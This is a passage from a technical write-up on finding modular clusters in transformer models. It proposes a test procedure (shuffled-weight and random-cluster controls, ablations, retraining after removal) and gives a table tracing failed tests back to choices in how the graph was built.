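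Clusters of correlated activity need an untrained model as a baseline, because they can reflect the architecture rather than anything the model has learned. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) linked residual coordinates whose values rose and fell together across 1,000 passages, and found between 6 and 87 communities per layer. These communities helped to describe how each layer responds to small changes in its input, and did so better than random groups of the same sizes. But this was also true in every layer of an untrained OLMo model, where the effect was stronger than in any of the trained models.

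In the finished OLMo model, coordinates with links to several communities had a larger effect on the next state of the stream in 24 of 32 layers, up from 14 a third of the way through training and zero before training. The communities also changed gradually with depth, which may be a problem for shared-stream graphs because they assign each coordinate to one cluster throughout the model.

### A test procedure

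A good test has to rule out several ordinary explanations for a promising result. We should choose the capabilities and the test texts before looking at the clusters, and then take these steps:

1. Score the graph against shuffled weights, and give the shuffles the same search for clusters and rotations. If the edges use activations, also score an untrained copy of the model.
2. Train a control model on the same text for the same number of steps, but without the penalty. In Zhang's study, finetuning alone changed how well single neurons distinguished classes more than pruning did.
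3. Switch off each cluster in turn, then all clusters but one, and finally all of them. The last run shows what the parts outside the clusters can do by themselves, which the GPT-2 experiments of Golechha and colleagues left open. Do every run both with the LayerNorm clamp and without it.
4. Repeat the runs with random clusters of the same size and composition. For four clusters in GPT-2 small, this means three random heads and 768 random neurons in every layer.
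5. Measure the loss on the target capability and on all the others, and look for double dissociations.
6. Delete the cluster for good, finetune the rest of the model on a little text from the target domain, and see how quickly the capability returns.

The random clusters matter because some capabilities are more fragile than others. Suppose switching off cluster A raises the loss by 0.6 on legal text and 0.1 on arithmetic, while switching off random clusters of the same size raises it by 0.5 and 0.1. Then almost any damage hurts legal text more, and the result is only weak evidence that A is specific to law. A second cluster that raises the loss on arithmetic but not on legal text would be much better evidence that the clusters separate capabilities. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) applies the same kind of control to training.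 It finetunes the modules associated with a skill and compares the result with finetuning an equally large random set, all the modules, or none.

Differences in loss are also hard to compare between capabilities, because an increase of 0.1 may be a small setback for one kind of text and a large one for another. The compute ratio solves this if we have the model's training checkpoints.

Removal looks weaker than it is in small models. Roland and colleagues found that the ratio for removed domains fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, even when the training data had never included those domains. They suspect that a small model's performance on any domain comes mostly from general knowledge of language, which removal leaves in place. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, removal should therefore aim to raise the loss on a domain to that of a model trained without it, not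 to cause complete failure.

Retraining shows whether a capability was removed or merely suppressed. Roland and colleagues finetuned each reduced model on 512 passages from the missing domain, about half a million tokens. The finetuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method that had adjusted the weights after training. Models with a GRAM module removed resisted retraining about as well as models that had never seen the domain. The comparison with models that had never seen the domain is important because any model will eventually learn a domain given enough text.

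If a test fails, the way it fails often points to a particular choice in the construction of the graph:

| Result | Choice to revisit |
|---|---|
| The score is no better than for shuffled weights | The basis of the residual stream |
| The score improved during training, but deleting the weights between clusters does as much damage as before | Edge weights that rescaling can change, such as those of separate query and key matrices |
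| Switching off a cluster changes the others even with all divisors fixed | Missing attention edges, or separate graphs whose clusters don't match |
| The other clusters copy the same content but attend to different tokens | Missing query-key edges, or heads without a home cluster |
| The other clusters change only when the divisors are free to change | One normalization for the whole stream |
| Every capability suffers, whichever cluster is off | No common cluster, or nodes as large as whole MLPs |
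| The model does almost as well with all clusters off | A graph that covers too little of the model |
| The capability returns after very little finetuning | A common cluster large enough to have learned it, or matrices outside the graph |

The clusters may be independent in every run, yet removing one may do no more specific damage than removing a randomly formed cluster, because each has learned a little of everything. Changing the graph, through a different basis or a better treatment of attention, won't fix this, since the weights already have the structure that the penalty encourages. The training has to make the clusters specialize, for example by using domain labels to decide which cluster learns from which text, as GRAM does with its modules.
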